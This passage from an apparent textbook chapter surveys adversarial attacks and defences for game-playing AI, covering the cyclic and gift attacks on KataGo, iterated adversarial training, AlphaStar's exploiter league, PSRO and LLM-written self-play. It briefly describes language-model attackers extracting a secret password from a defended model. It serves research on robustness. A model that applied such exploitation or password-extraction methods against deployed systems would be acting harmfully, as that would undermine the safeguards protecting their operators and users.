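The attacker was a program of KataGo's type, with a smaller network that started from random weights. In ordinary self-play, the search uses the player's own network to predict the opponent's replies, which makes sense because the opponent is a copy. Against a different opponent, it would predict the wrong moves. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the search to use the attacker's network on the attacker's turns and draw moves from the victim's network on the victim's turns. This treats the victim as though it played without searching,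 which is inaccurate, but simulating the victim's search as well would have multiplied the attacker's computation by the victim's number of visits.

A random network loses every game against the full KataGo, so the researchers first trained the attacker against early versions from KataGo's published training history. They moved on to later versions as the attacker began to win, and then gradually increased the victim's visits.

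The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. It left a few stray stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without removing them. The attacker then passed too, and under the rules KataGo was using, the stray stones stopped that territory from counting. The attacker won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo played without search. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

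They then ran the attack again on the patched program and got a very different attacker, which wins by capturing a ring of stones. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, outlines this cyclic attack as follows.

1. The attacker builds a small group, and the victim surrounds it with a connected ring of stones.
2. The attacker surrounds the ring from outside and takes away its liberties.
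3. The victim could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but plays elsewhere.
4. The attacker fills the ring's last liberty and captures it, which usually decides the game.

The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour a move on a fast home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. Timbers and colleagues had also attacked a copy of AlphaZero, winning 65% of games when the copy used 800 visits.

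The cyclic attacker loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat amateurs. Wang and colleagues contrast this with earlier research suggesting that games like Go become more transitive as players improve. At 4,096 visits, KataGo lost 97% of its games to the attacker. If each side plays each colour equally often, its exploitability was therefore at least 47 percentage points of win rate.

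People can copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program, at 100,000 visits. The trained attacker did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against a third program, ELF OpenGo. These win rates are still remarkable for a player that amateurs can beat, and they show that KataGo is not the only program with the flaw.

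### Three definitions of robustness

Tseng and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Wang's, tried to defend Go programs against such attacks. No Go program is perfect, so they first proposed three definitions of success.

A program is human-robust if letting an ordinary competent player take over at certain moments would not substantially improve its results. An all-knowing observer picks the moments, but the player gets no hindsight and has to choose the better move consistently and on purpose. The 2022 KataGo fails this test because an amateur who took over in time would capture the group inside the ring.

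Training-compute robustness is the amount of computing needed to train a successful attacker. For a victim $\pi$ and a level $p$, it can be written as

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\;\big\{\,C(T) : \Pr[\pi_T \text{ beats } \pi] \ge 1-p\,\big\}$$

where $T$ is a way of training an attacker, $C(T)$ is its cost and $\pi_T$ is the attacker it produces, which may use no more computing per move than the victim. Any successful attack gives an upper bound on $R_p$, but no experiment can give a lower one, because someone may find a cheaper method. The cost of training the victim is always an upper bound for $p = 50\%$, since a copy of the victim would win half its games. Tseng and colleagues therefore report an attacker's cost as a share of the victim's.

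Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which a victim's results improve as it gets more search. The baseline is how the victim performs against a copy of itself when the victim's visits increase and the copy's stay fixed. If the victim needs more visits to overcome an attacker than to overcome the copy, search is not correcting the weakness efficiently.

### Starting self-play from rings

KataGo's developers began work on the first defence in December 2022, soon after the cyclic attack became known. They started 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more examples. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo was limited to 32 visits.

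Wang and colleagues then continued training the attacker against the newer networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues did the same against KataGo's networks of December 2023 and May 2024. The table shows how each attacker performed against its target network, which used 4,096 visits. A GPU-day is one day of computing on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor.

| KataGo network | Attacker's win rate | GPU-days of extra attacker training | Attacker's total GPU-days |
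|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no cyclic positions in training | 97% | – | 2,223 |
| May 2023 | 47% | 1,155 | 3,378 |
| December 2023 | 65% | 1,098 | 4,476 |
| May 2024 | 75% | 293 | 3,671 |

The last two attackers both started from the one trained against the May 2023 network. All of them capture rings of stones, but the shape varies, and the attacker trained against the May 2024 network tends to capture an unusually large, oblong ring. This attacker still won 56% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. In total, its training used 9% as much compute as the victim's.

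Between the December and May networks, the developers added positions from the newest attacks to KataGo's training. This reduced the December attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits from 65% to 3%. KataGo had learned to handle the kinds of ring in its training data, but a new attacker found another kind with only 293 GPU-days of compute.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that does not use rings. To encourage variety, they trained one attacker from an early version of the original, saved before it discovered the cyclic attack. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, after training with 6% of the compute used to train the victim. Its method, called the gift attack, depends on the superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position. The victim adds a stone next to a single stone of its own, and the attacker captures both. Normally the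 victim could then take back the capturing stone, but here that would recreate the position from before it added the stone, so superko forbids it. This lets the attacker rescue a group that had been dead.

KataGo made this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by superko. David Wu examined the network's outputs and gave a likely explanation in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the 2024 results. The same shape is fairly common in ordinary games, where the moves come in a different order and the gift does no harm. When Wu changed the superko rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. So KataGo had learned the shortcut of treating the shape as harmless, because it nearly always is.

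The trap is only two or three moves deep, so search finds it more easily than a threatened ring, and the attack gets weaker as the victim's visits increase. The attack is also hard for people to learn, although *Adversarial policies in Go* includes a game in which Pelrine used it to beat the December network, which was playing with a single visit. After the developers added examples to KataGo's training, the gift attacker lost all 200 of its games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

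### Nine rounds of attack and repair

KataGo's developers had to keep normal play strong, so they gave cyclic positions only a tiny share of training. Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up some strength for safety. Their second defence was iterated adversarial training, starting with the June 2022 network and the original cyclic attacker. In each round they trained the victim, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then froze the victim and trained the attacker to beat it again.

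Over nine rounds, each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest attacker at 256 visits, though rarely all of them. The ninth victim also beat the earlier attackers, probably because its training data still contained games from every previous round. It therefore did not cycle like the players in PATROL's matching pennies. Instead, each new attacker found a kind of ring that no earlier round had covered.

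The researchers trained a ninth attacker after finishing the last defence. It won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training, including all the earlier rounds, used 26% as much compute as the victim's.

This attacker had practised against the victim's predecessors, which an outsider might not be able to do. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained another attacker without access to the intermediate victims, starting from the early version they had used for the gift attack. It won 81% of games at 512 visits with just under 5% of the victim's training compute. They called it the atari attacker because it leaves many of its own stones in atari (with only one liberty left).

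The atari attack is a more complicated cyclic attack. The victim builds a ring that includes bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap of one space. A bamboo joint is normally a secure connection, because if the opponent plays in one half of the gap, the owner can play in the other. At the end of the attack, the attacker threatens to cut a joint. The victim connects it, which uses up a liberty the ring needs, and the attacker captures the ring on the next move. The victim could have escaped by capturing one of the many stones the attacker had left in atari.

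More search helps the defended network a lot. The atari attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. A third attacker, which begins each game by passing several times, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The original attacker, by contrast, had generalised rapidly from low visits to high ones against the undefended network. The nine rounds therefore did protect the network at high visits against outside attackers with a limited budget, but the ninth attacker shows that the weakness remained.

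The protection also made the victim somewhat weaker in ordinary play. It lost 66% of its games against the June 2022 network it had started from, with 4,096 visits for each side.

Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 spent on the victims. Each round, the victim is already a strong player and only has to learn to stop one fixed opponent. The attacker then starts out losing most of its games and has to discover something new. Its training games also take more compute as it improves, because the victim needs more search to resist it. In the fourth round, the victim took 8 GPU-days to train and the attacker took 1,195, though the researchers think a better training schedule could have saved 420 of these. In three later rounds, the attackers got stuck and never became much of a threat except to victims using very few visits.

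The ratio seems to favour defenders, but a defender who uses this method has to produce attackers as well, while an outsider only has to find one attack that works. Producing attackers to train against took nearly all of the compute used for the defence, which is why the researchers stopped after nine rounds.

### Changing the network

All the vulnerable programs that anyone had examined closely used convolutional networks, so the third defence used a vision transformer instead. A convolutional layer computes the value at each point mainly from the adjacent points, so information needs many layers to cross the board. A vision transformer divides the board into small patches and lets each patch use information from every other patch in a single layer, which might make it easier to recognise a large ring.

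Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer entirely on games it played against itself. It was weaker than KataGo for the same amount of computing, but it won two of three games against professionals. *Adversarial policies in Go* rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits.

The original cyclic attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Adapting the attacker to the transformer took about 410 GPU-days. Its total training used 467% as much compute as the transformer's, a high ratio because the transformer had received only 563 GPU-days of training and because the total includes training the original cyclic attacker, which used most of the compute.

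A network that alternated between convolutional and transformer layers did better in a less demanding test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained this mixed network and an ordinary convolutional one on a million games between strong human players. Each network then played 720 games against the original cyclic attacker, starting from 24 positions in which a ring was already on the board. The convolutional network lost 70% of its games and the mixed one lost 24%.

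The mixed network was also better at predicting which stones would survive, so it probably recognised rings more reliably. However, Ju and colleagues tested it only against an attacker trained to beat KataGo. Retraining KataGo had reduced that attacker's win rate to almost zero, but new attackers could still beat the retrained program.

### Why rings fool the programs

David Wu proposed an explanation for these failures in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. To judge whether a group is in danger, the network has to estimate the group's liberties. A simple way to do this with local steps is to pass a running total from stone to stone. If a stone receives a total of three from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty to the north, it passes a total of four to the west. This gives the right answer in a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the total can go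 round and count the same liberties again, so a ring about to be captured can look safe.

Wu offers good evidence that the ring itself matters. When he edited a misjudged position to break the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, KataGo judged the position correctly. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, which either completed or broke a ring. A few channels in one layer responded very differently, and retraining on cyclic positions changed those channels in a similar way. This fits Wu's theory but does not show that the channels count liberties. Wu was over 70% confident that the theory was broadly right.

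To count correctly, the network would have to track which stones it had already counted, which takes more capacity. Wu estimates that large rings in real danger occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training does little to teach the network the harder rule. The simpler rule is a shortcut, like following the opponent's paddle in Pong.

The theory was partly that convolutional networks are vulnerable because they pass information in small steps. A commenter on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* went further and suggested that retraining such a network only moves the weakness around, "like squeezing a balloon". The vision transformer was also vulnerable, so convolution can't be the sole cause, at least for transformers of that size. Ju and colleagues' results suggest that the type of network still affects how serious the problem is.

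Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause. KataGo trains against an opponent that is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way. If both sides evaluate a ring as safe, neither is likely to attack one, and the mistake goes unexploited. An opponent that evaluated positions differently might have found it early in training.

But Ju's convolutional network learned from human games and misjudged rings too, so this kind of flaw does not require self-play. Large rings in danger are rare in both kinds of training, which explains the results better than self-play or convolution alone. Self-play against an identical opponent still matters because it keeps these rings rare, whereas an opponent rewarded for finding mistakes would make them common.

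Rarity also helps explain why the repairs don't last. Rings differ in size, in number of liberties, and in whether they have an eye or surround a living group, among other things. Wu points out that these features can combine in an enormous number of ways, and that what the network learns from ordinary fights does not carry over well enough to fights involving rings. A human who understands one cyclic attack can usually stop them all, but KataGo has to learn many of them separately.

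### Whether enough repairs could work

The defences stopped every fixed attack with little computing, so Tseng and colleagues hope that a program trained against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually have no weaknesses that an attacker could find in practice. Attacking also became harder. The original attacker won 97% of games against an undefended network at 4,096 visits, but no later attacker did as well against a defended one at that setting, even with more total training. Wang and colleagues had also found that an attacker needed more computing for each gain in win rate against a defended KataGo, and thought that much more training of this kind might make attacks impractical.

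KataGo's record after May 2023 does not show steady progress in that direction. The attacker trained against the May 2024 network needed about a quarter as much extra training as the one trained against the December 2023 network, and it won more often. Tseng and colleagues attribute the difference to a slow training schedule and bad luck for the December attacker, rather than to a weaker victim. This is plausible because the newer attacker also beat the December network. But if luck can change the amount of training an attacker needs by a factor of nearly four, a few attacks cannot establish whether a program is getting safer.

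Search does not solve the problem either. The defended programs needed more extra visits to recover against the strongest attackers than to beat copies of themselves. None of the programs was human-robust, because an amateur could almost always have avoided the losing moves.

Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to train attackers with less compute, so that attacks can be collected faster. They also mention alternatives to ordinary self-play, such as PSRO, which trains against a growing population of opponents, and DeepNash, which aims for an equilibrium. Another option is to let the victim keep learning while it is under attack, so that attackers no longer face a fixed opponent.

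### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has changed considerably since these tests. Its developers kept training it on known blind spots during 2025, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page. In July 2026 they released the first official version that supports transformers, and in August they began using transformer networks to generate self-play games for the main training run. In the update log on KataGo's training site, they describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all the earlier ones, but do not mention cyclic attacks.

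No one appears to have published a test of a 2025 or 2026 network against an attacker trained to beat it, so it is unclear whether the current KataGo still loses to cyclic attacks. The switch to transformers is weak evidence that it doesn't. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues attacked was much weaker and had never trained on seeded cyclic positions, but its failure shows that processing the whole board at once is not a sufficient defence. The old attackers would probably fail against the new networks, as they did against the May 2024 one. A more informative test would freeze a current network and continue training the May 2024 attacker against it, initially for the 293 GPU-days that were enough last time.

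## StarCraft II and training against a league of exploiters

KataGo's developers repaired weaknesses one at a time, after an attacker had found them. DeepMind included attackers from the start when it trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar trained in a population of agents, some of which were trained only to beat the others. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster level, the highest league of human players.

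In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time. A player who loses every building loses the game. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and suit different strategies. Players see only what their own units can see. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, with roughly $10^{26}$ possible choices at each step.

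### Why plain self-play forgets

Armies in StarCraft II can beat one another in a cycle. DeepMind's article *AlphaStar* (2019) compares three Protoss units, the Void Ray, the Stalker and the Immortal, to rock, paper and scissors. Self-play can therefore keep returning to the same strategies, because nothing rewards an agent for remembering how to beat armies that its latest copy no longer uses.

Self-play also tends to drop strategies that take a long time to learn. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues give the example of an agent that fights well with ground units. If it starts building aircraft, it does worse at first because it can't use them yet, and random exploration is very unlikely to find the thousands of steps needed to use them well. Once the agent stops building aircraft, its copies do too, so neither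 side gets any practice against aircraft.

### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, which G. W. Brown described in 1951, trains each new policy against the average of all the earlier ones rather than against the latest one alone. The table shows the method applied to rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock. When two moves are equally good, the player switches to the one it did not play last.

| Round | Move added | Rock, paper and scissors so far | Best response to that mixture | Exploitability of the mixture |
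|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 1, 0, 0 | paper | 1 |
| 2 | paper | 1, 1, 0 | paper | 1/2 |
| 3 | paper | 1, 2, 0 | paper or scissors | 1/3 |
| 4 | scissors | 1, 2, 1 | scissors | 1/4 |
| 5 | scissors | 1, 2, 2 | scissors | 1/5 |
| 6 | scissors | 1, 2, 3 | scissors or rock | 1/6 |
| 7 | rock | 2, 2, 3 | rock | 1/7 |

After round 3, for example, the mixture is one third rock and two thirds paper. Scissors loses to rock and beats paper, so it averages −1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3 against the mixture. The mixture's exploitability keeps falling towards zero, while plain self-play on this game never gets below 1. Each move alone still has an exploitability of 1, so the player has to draw one of its past policies at random before every game.

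In any two-player zero-sum game, the mixture approaches a Nash equilibrium, provided each new policy is a best response. In a large game this takes too long, because the learner plays most of its games against old opponents that it already beats almost every time. A rare but strong counter-strategy also has little weight in the average. If one past player in a hundred always beats the learner, ignoring that player lowers the learner's average win rate by only one percentage point. DeepMind found that fictitious self-play was not enough to produce strong StarCraft agents.

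### Policy-space response oracles

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) proposed a more general method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), in which an oracle is a training routine that returns an approximate best response.

1. Give each player a population containing one policy, such as random play.
2. Play the policies against each other and record the average scores in a table.
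3. Treat the table as a small game in which choosing a move means choosing a whole policy, and compute a mixture $\sigma$ over each player's policies.
4. For each player $i$, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the other side's mixture.
5. Add the new policies to the populations and go back to step 2.

If $u_i(\pi,\mu)$ is player $i$'s expected score with policy $\pi$ against $\mu$, step 4 looks for

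$$\pi_i' \approx \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\sigma_{-i}}\left[u_i(\pi,\mu)\right]$$

where $\sigma_{-i}$ is the opponent's mixture. The choice of mixture in step 3 makes the difference between several older methods. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives self-play, and equal weights give fictitious play. Using a Nash equilibrium of the table gives a method known as double oracle. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes out all three as programs that are identical except for the line that sets these weights.

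Double oracle solves rock-paper-scissors with three policies. It starts with rock and adds paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium for those two moves is all paper, and the next best response is scissors. Exploitability stays at 1, no better than under self-play, until all three moves are included. The equilibrium is then the equal mixture, and exploitability drops to zero. Lanctot and colleagues note that in the worst case the method has to include every strategy in the game, as it does here, but they cite evidence that many games need far fewer.

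Training only against equilibrium opponents also gives the new policy no practice in situations that those opponents never reach. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy in the population at least a small share of the games.

They also measured how badly co-adaptation hurts agents without this protection. Pairs of agents learned laser tag together on small maps. The researchers repeated the training with different random seeds and then swapped partners between runs. With $\bar D$ as the average combined score of agents that had trained together and $\bar O$ as the average for agents from different runs, the proportional loss is

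$$R_- = \frac{\bar D-\bar O}{\bar D}$$

On three maps the loss was 34%, 63% and 72%, even though every run had used the same settings. A parallel version of PSRO cut it to 6%, 8% and 15%. Those agents drew from a mixture of their policies. When they played only their newest policy, the loss was 15%, 27% and 12%, so a single policy kept much of the benefit. In a game of collecting apples, where the agents hardly affect each other, there was almost no loss to begin with.

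Researchers still test new versions of PSRO mostly on games small enough for them to compute exploitability exactly. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026), for instance, uses two simplified forms of poker, a dice game and a bidding game.

### AlphaStar's league

Vinyals and colleagues started from imitation rather than random play, training networks to predict human actions in 971,000 recorded games. The resulting agents already played better than 84% of ranked humans. Reinforcement learning then improved copies of these agents in a league, a growing collection of the learning agents and their frozen earlier versions. Training penalised agents for drifting far from the imitation policy and, in some games, rewarded the main agents for following a strategy sampled from human play. These rewards kept less popular strategies in use.

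The league had three kinds of learner. Main agents were trained to beat every player in the league, main exploiters to beat only the main agents, and league exploiters to find strategies that no player in the league could beat. An exploiter's strategy might itself be easy to beat.

| Learner | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Reset to the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 50% past players, chosen by priority; 35% current main agents; 15% past main exploiters and older main players it can no longer beat | at regular intervals | never |
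| Main exploiter | current main agents, with some games against their earlier copies while it is losing heavily | after beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | every time |
| League exploiter | past players, chosen by priority | after beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | 25% of the time |

The priority rule, prioritised fictitious self-play, favours opponents that the agent still loses to. Agent $A$ meets a frozen player $B$ from the candidate set $\mathcal{C}$ with probability

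$$\frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C\in\mathcal{C}} f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])}$$

The default weighting is $f_{\text{hard}}(x)=(1-x)^p$, where $x$ is the agent's probability of beating an opponent and a larger $p$ concentrates more games on the hardest opponents. Suppose an agent beats three players in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. With $p=2$, it plays them in 1%, 28% and 71% of its games, respectively. It never plays an opponent it always beats. This weighting pushes the agent towards good worst-case performance, whereas fictitious play aims for good average performance.

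An agent that plays only opponents far above its level learns little. The league therefore uses $f_{\text{var}}(x)=x(1-x)$ for main exploiters and for struggling main agents. This is the same product that measures the learning signal in the Elo model. This weighting would give the three players 18%, 50% and 32% of the games.

Main exploiters serve much the same purpose as the attackers trained against KataGo, but the agents they attack keep learning. Frozen copies of the exploiters stay in the league, so the main agents have to keep beating old attacks while they face new ones. Resetting an exploiter encourages it to find a different weakness.

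The full league had three main agents (one for each race), three main exploiters and six league exploiters. Each trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's TPU chips, and together they produced almost 900 frozen players.

That scale matters because a reset exploiter has to catch up with a main agent that never stops training. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to reproduce the league with less compute. Giving exploiters as many training steps as DeepMind did would have taken more than ten days per cycle. With fewer steps, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, and the problem got worse as training went on. Exploiters that get too few steps can therefore do little to expose the main agent's weaknesses.

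### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the method by training smaller leagues with and without them, on one map with only Protoss players. They rated the main agents with a version of the Elo system. They also compared whole leagues by relative population performance, which is one league's expected result against another when each plays its best mixture of agents.

| League | Rating of the main agents | Relative population performance |
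|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

A gap of 284 points means winning about three games in four under the paper's rating formula. Some of that gap may come from the choice of test opponents. Seventeen of those opponents followed strategies the researchers picked by hand, but another 20 were league exploiters from the full training run, which gave an advantage to agents that had practised against league exploiters.

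A separate comparison varied how the main agents chose opponents, with no exploiters in the league.

| Opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current agents only (self-play) | 1519 | 46% |
| All past players equally (fictitious self-play) | 1143 | about 70% |
| Past players by priority | 1273 | about 70% |
| Half current agents, half past players by priority | 1540 | about 70% |

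Self-play was nearly the best method by rating, but its agents forgot how to beat earlier opponents, which the ratings did not show. Agents trained with fictitious self-play kept that ability but learned slowly. Combining self-play with the priority rule produced agents that learned quickly and forgot little.

In the full league, the main agents nearly always beat their own earlier versions. Among the Protoss players, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved an exploiter and about 200 that involved only main agents. The main agents had largely stopped cycling between strategies, although strategies in StarCraft II were still not transitive.

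The main agents also improved against the 17 hand-picked strategies, which included rushing with cannons and building flying units early. None of these opponents took part in the league, so this is a held-out test. Main exploiters did worse as training progressed, which Vinyals and colleagues take as another sign of growing robustness. This is weaker evidence, because each exploiter restarted from the same imitation policy and had limited time to catch up with main agents that kept improving. The later exploiters might have won with more training.

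### Results against people, and the missing attack

The finished agents played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service. They saw the game through a movable camera, as people do, and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Their ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, which placed them above 99.8% of ranked players.

AlphaStar played anonymously, which made these results a fair estimate of its ordinary strength but also made it hard for opponents to study it. The final agents played only 30 games with each race, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional who had lost 5–0 to an early version, said of the later system, "I can still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

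No one appears to have frozen the final AlphaStar and trained a new adversary against it using a lot of compute. We can't predict from AlphaStar's high ranking how it would fare, because KataGo was far stronger than nearly all its human opponents when attackers first beat it. AlphaStar's training against hundreds of exploiters in the league is some reason to expect it to hold up better, but KataGo still lost to a new attacker after nine rounds of attack and repair.

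### Games shaped like spinning tops

The number of opponents a league needs depends on how many strategies beat one another in cycles. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy share the shape of a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of different strategies that form cycles at that level of skill. At the bottom are the few strategies that lose to everything. The middle is wide because there are many ways to be mediocre. The shape narrows again near the top because very strong players win mostly through skill, not because their style suits the opponent.

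They prove that the cycles can be enormous. Suppose each player can send the other $n$ bits of information through its moves while either side can still win. One can then construct $2^n$ numbered strategies. Each strategy uses its opening moves to send its number, and reads the opponent's number from theirs. It then checks a fixed list of which strategy beats which, and the listed loser loses on purpose. The list can be anything, so it can form a cycle through all $2^n$ strategies. In Go, each player can encode about 1,000 bits by the order in which it fills its half of the board, so Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. No one would play this way to win, and the proof shows that long cycles exist but doesn't show that games narrow towards the top.

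An idealised game with separate layers of skill shows why population size matters. Every strategy in a layer beats everything in the layers below, and cycles occur only within a layer. If the population contains a whole layer, a new policy that beats every member of the population must come from a higher layer. If even one strategy in the layer is missing, the new policy might be that one, and training can cycle. To rule this out, the population has to be as large as the layer it needs to get past. Training that starts near the bottom has to pass through the largest layer, so it needs a population of that size.

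This helps explain why AlphaStar began with imitation. A policy that already plays like a competent human starts above much of the wide middle and needs fewer opponents to keep improving. Czarnecki and colleagues predict that the number of opponents needed keeps shrinking as agents get stronger.

The researchers tested the idea on nine games, using about 1,000 players for most of them. The players were search programs with different search depths and random seeds, including some that tried to lose. Real games do not have clean layers, so the researchers found an equilibrium among all the players, set aside the players used in it as the strongest cluster, and repeated this with the rest. The clusters were largest at middling skill. In simulated training, small populations cycled, but above a critical population size, training converged to the best strategies in almost all the games. The critical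 size differed between games, and there is no simple way to measure the width of a large game's widest layer in advance.

Games between humans show a similar pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds the most cycling among players rated about 1300 to 1700, well below master level, and *JiangJun* (2023) finds the same general shape in Chinese chess.

KataGo does not fit the account well, because it loses to a cyclic attacker that amateurs can beat. If the game had clean layers, all three would have to share one layer that stretched from amateur to superhuman play. The likely reason is that search programs and human players seldom use strategies as strange as those an attacker finds. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves warn that learning algorithms may suffer more from cycles than humans do, because training can find weak strategies that happen to beat the required opponents.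 A population that covers every sensible style of play may therefore still be too small to protect against an adversary.

### Leagues put to the test in Street Fighter

In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained agents to play the fighting game *Street Fighter II* from the screen alone, with both players controlling the same character, Ryu. They first trained an agent with PPO against the game's hardest built-in opponent, then used it as the starting point for five multi-agent methods, including PSRO and a league modelled on AlphaStar's. Finally, they subjected the best agent from each method to an attack that AlphaStar never faced, in which they froze the agent and trained a new PPO exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving.

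The table gives separate figures for agents playing on the left and right of the screen. Exploiter win rates are averages over three runs and vary by up to about five points.

| Training method | Training steps, in millions | Elo | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | – | – | 99% / 99% |
| Two agents learning together | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| The same, at different learning speeds | 51 / 46 | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
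| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

Li and colleagues conclude that methods such as PSRO and the league make agents more robust than training against the built-in opponent alone. The improvement is small, and an opponent that wins 94% of games instead of 99% has still found a serious weakness. The league used about 14 times as many steps as training two agents together and produced agents with much higher Elo, but they were no harder to exploit. People also beat the agents fairly consistently by staying in a defensive posture and timing low kicks well.

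These agents were much weaker than AlphaStar. The built-in opponent had a higher Elo rating than most of them, and they had no human games to learn from. A league on AlphaStar's scale might therefore not fail as badly, but the results show that an agent trained against exploiters can still lose to a new one. Ding's 2026 thesis repeats the comparison with the same figures.

Human data does not seem to be enough either. *VGC-Bench* (2025) describes agents for competitive Pokémon battles that first learned by imitating human players. The strongest agent then improved through fictitious play and won some matches against a player who had qualified for the world championships. But new exploiters trained for 3 million steps won nearly 100% of games against each of the four agents tested. Strong human players also learned to beat the best agent after enough games in a row. AlphaStar's anonymous matches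 ruled out this kind of repeated play.

Measured exploitability can also depend on details of the reward. In *UC-PSRO* (2026), a study of simulated swarms, a tenfold advantage for self-play disappeared when the researchers corrected the reward.

### Opponents written by a language model

Exploiters that start from the same network and learn by small adjustments may keep finding similar strategies. In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) have a language model write each policy as a program. The model can replace a rule for driving in circles with a tree search in one step, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would have to pass through many intermediate policies that might all play badly.

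The simplest version keeps one program for each side. The language model reads both programs and the score of their match, writes a better program for one side, and then does the same for the other. Like plain self-play, this prepares each program for a single opponent.

Quality-Diversity Self-Play, the most successful version, keeps an archive of programs for each side and builds it up as follows.

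1. Draw one program from each archive and play them against each other.
2. Show the language model the programs, their score and some similar programs, and ask for something new.
3. Convert the new program's text into a list of 64 numbers and use it to find the most similar programs in the archive.
4. Ask the language model whether the new program is truly different from these.
5. If it is, add it to the archive. If not, compare it with its nearest neighbour and keep whichever performs better.

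A weak but unusual program can survive because it competes only with programs like itself. This serves the same purpose as resetting exploiters in AlphaStar's league but protects variety more directly. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) also uses language models to generate policies for games between several agents.

Dharna and colleagues tested their methods on Car Tag, in which a pursuer tries to catch an evader. The archives came to include simple hand-written rules, tree searches and programs that used reinforcement learning. The best programs from both the simplest version and the quality-diversity version outperformed strong human designs. In a second game, Gandalf, one side tried to extract a secret password from a language model while the other protected the password. The attackers broke through six increasingly strong defences, and the method could then write patches for the weaknesses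 they found.

Such an archive's value to a league depends on whether its programs win in different ways. The novelty check compares the programs' text, not their results against a range of opponents. Two programs that look quite different may exploit the same weakness, and a small change to one line might create an attack the defender has never faced.

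## Poker and Stratego, games of hidden information

In Go, both players see the whole board, so a perfect player could always make the same move in a given position. Poker players hold cards that their opponents can't see. If a player's bets always mean the same thing, opponents can work out what those cards are, so good players have to randomise their bets. This makes poker and similar games hard for self-play, and researchers disagree about whether ordinary reinforcement learning can handle them.

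### Why a poker player has to bluff

Kuhn poker is small enough to work through by hand. The deck consists of a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. Player 1 either passes or bets another chip. After a pass, player 2 can bet or pass, and if both pass, the higher card wins. A player facing a bet can fold and lose the pot, or call by adding a chip, in which case the higher card wins.

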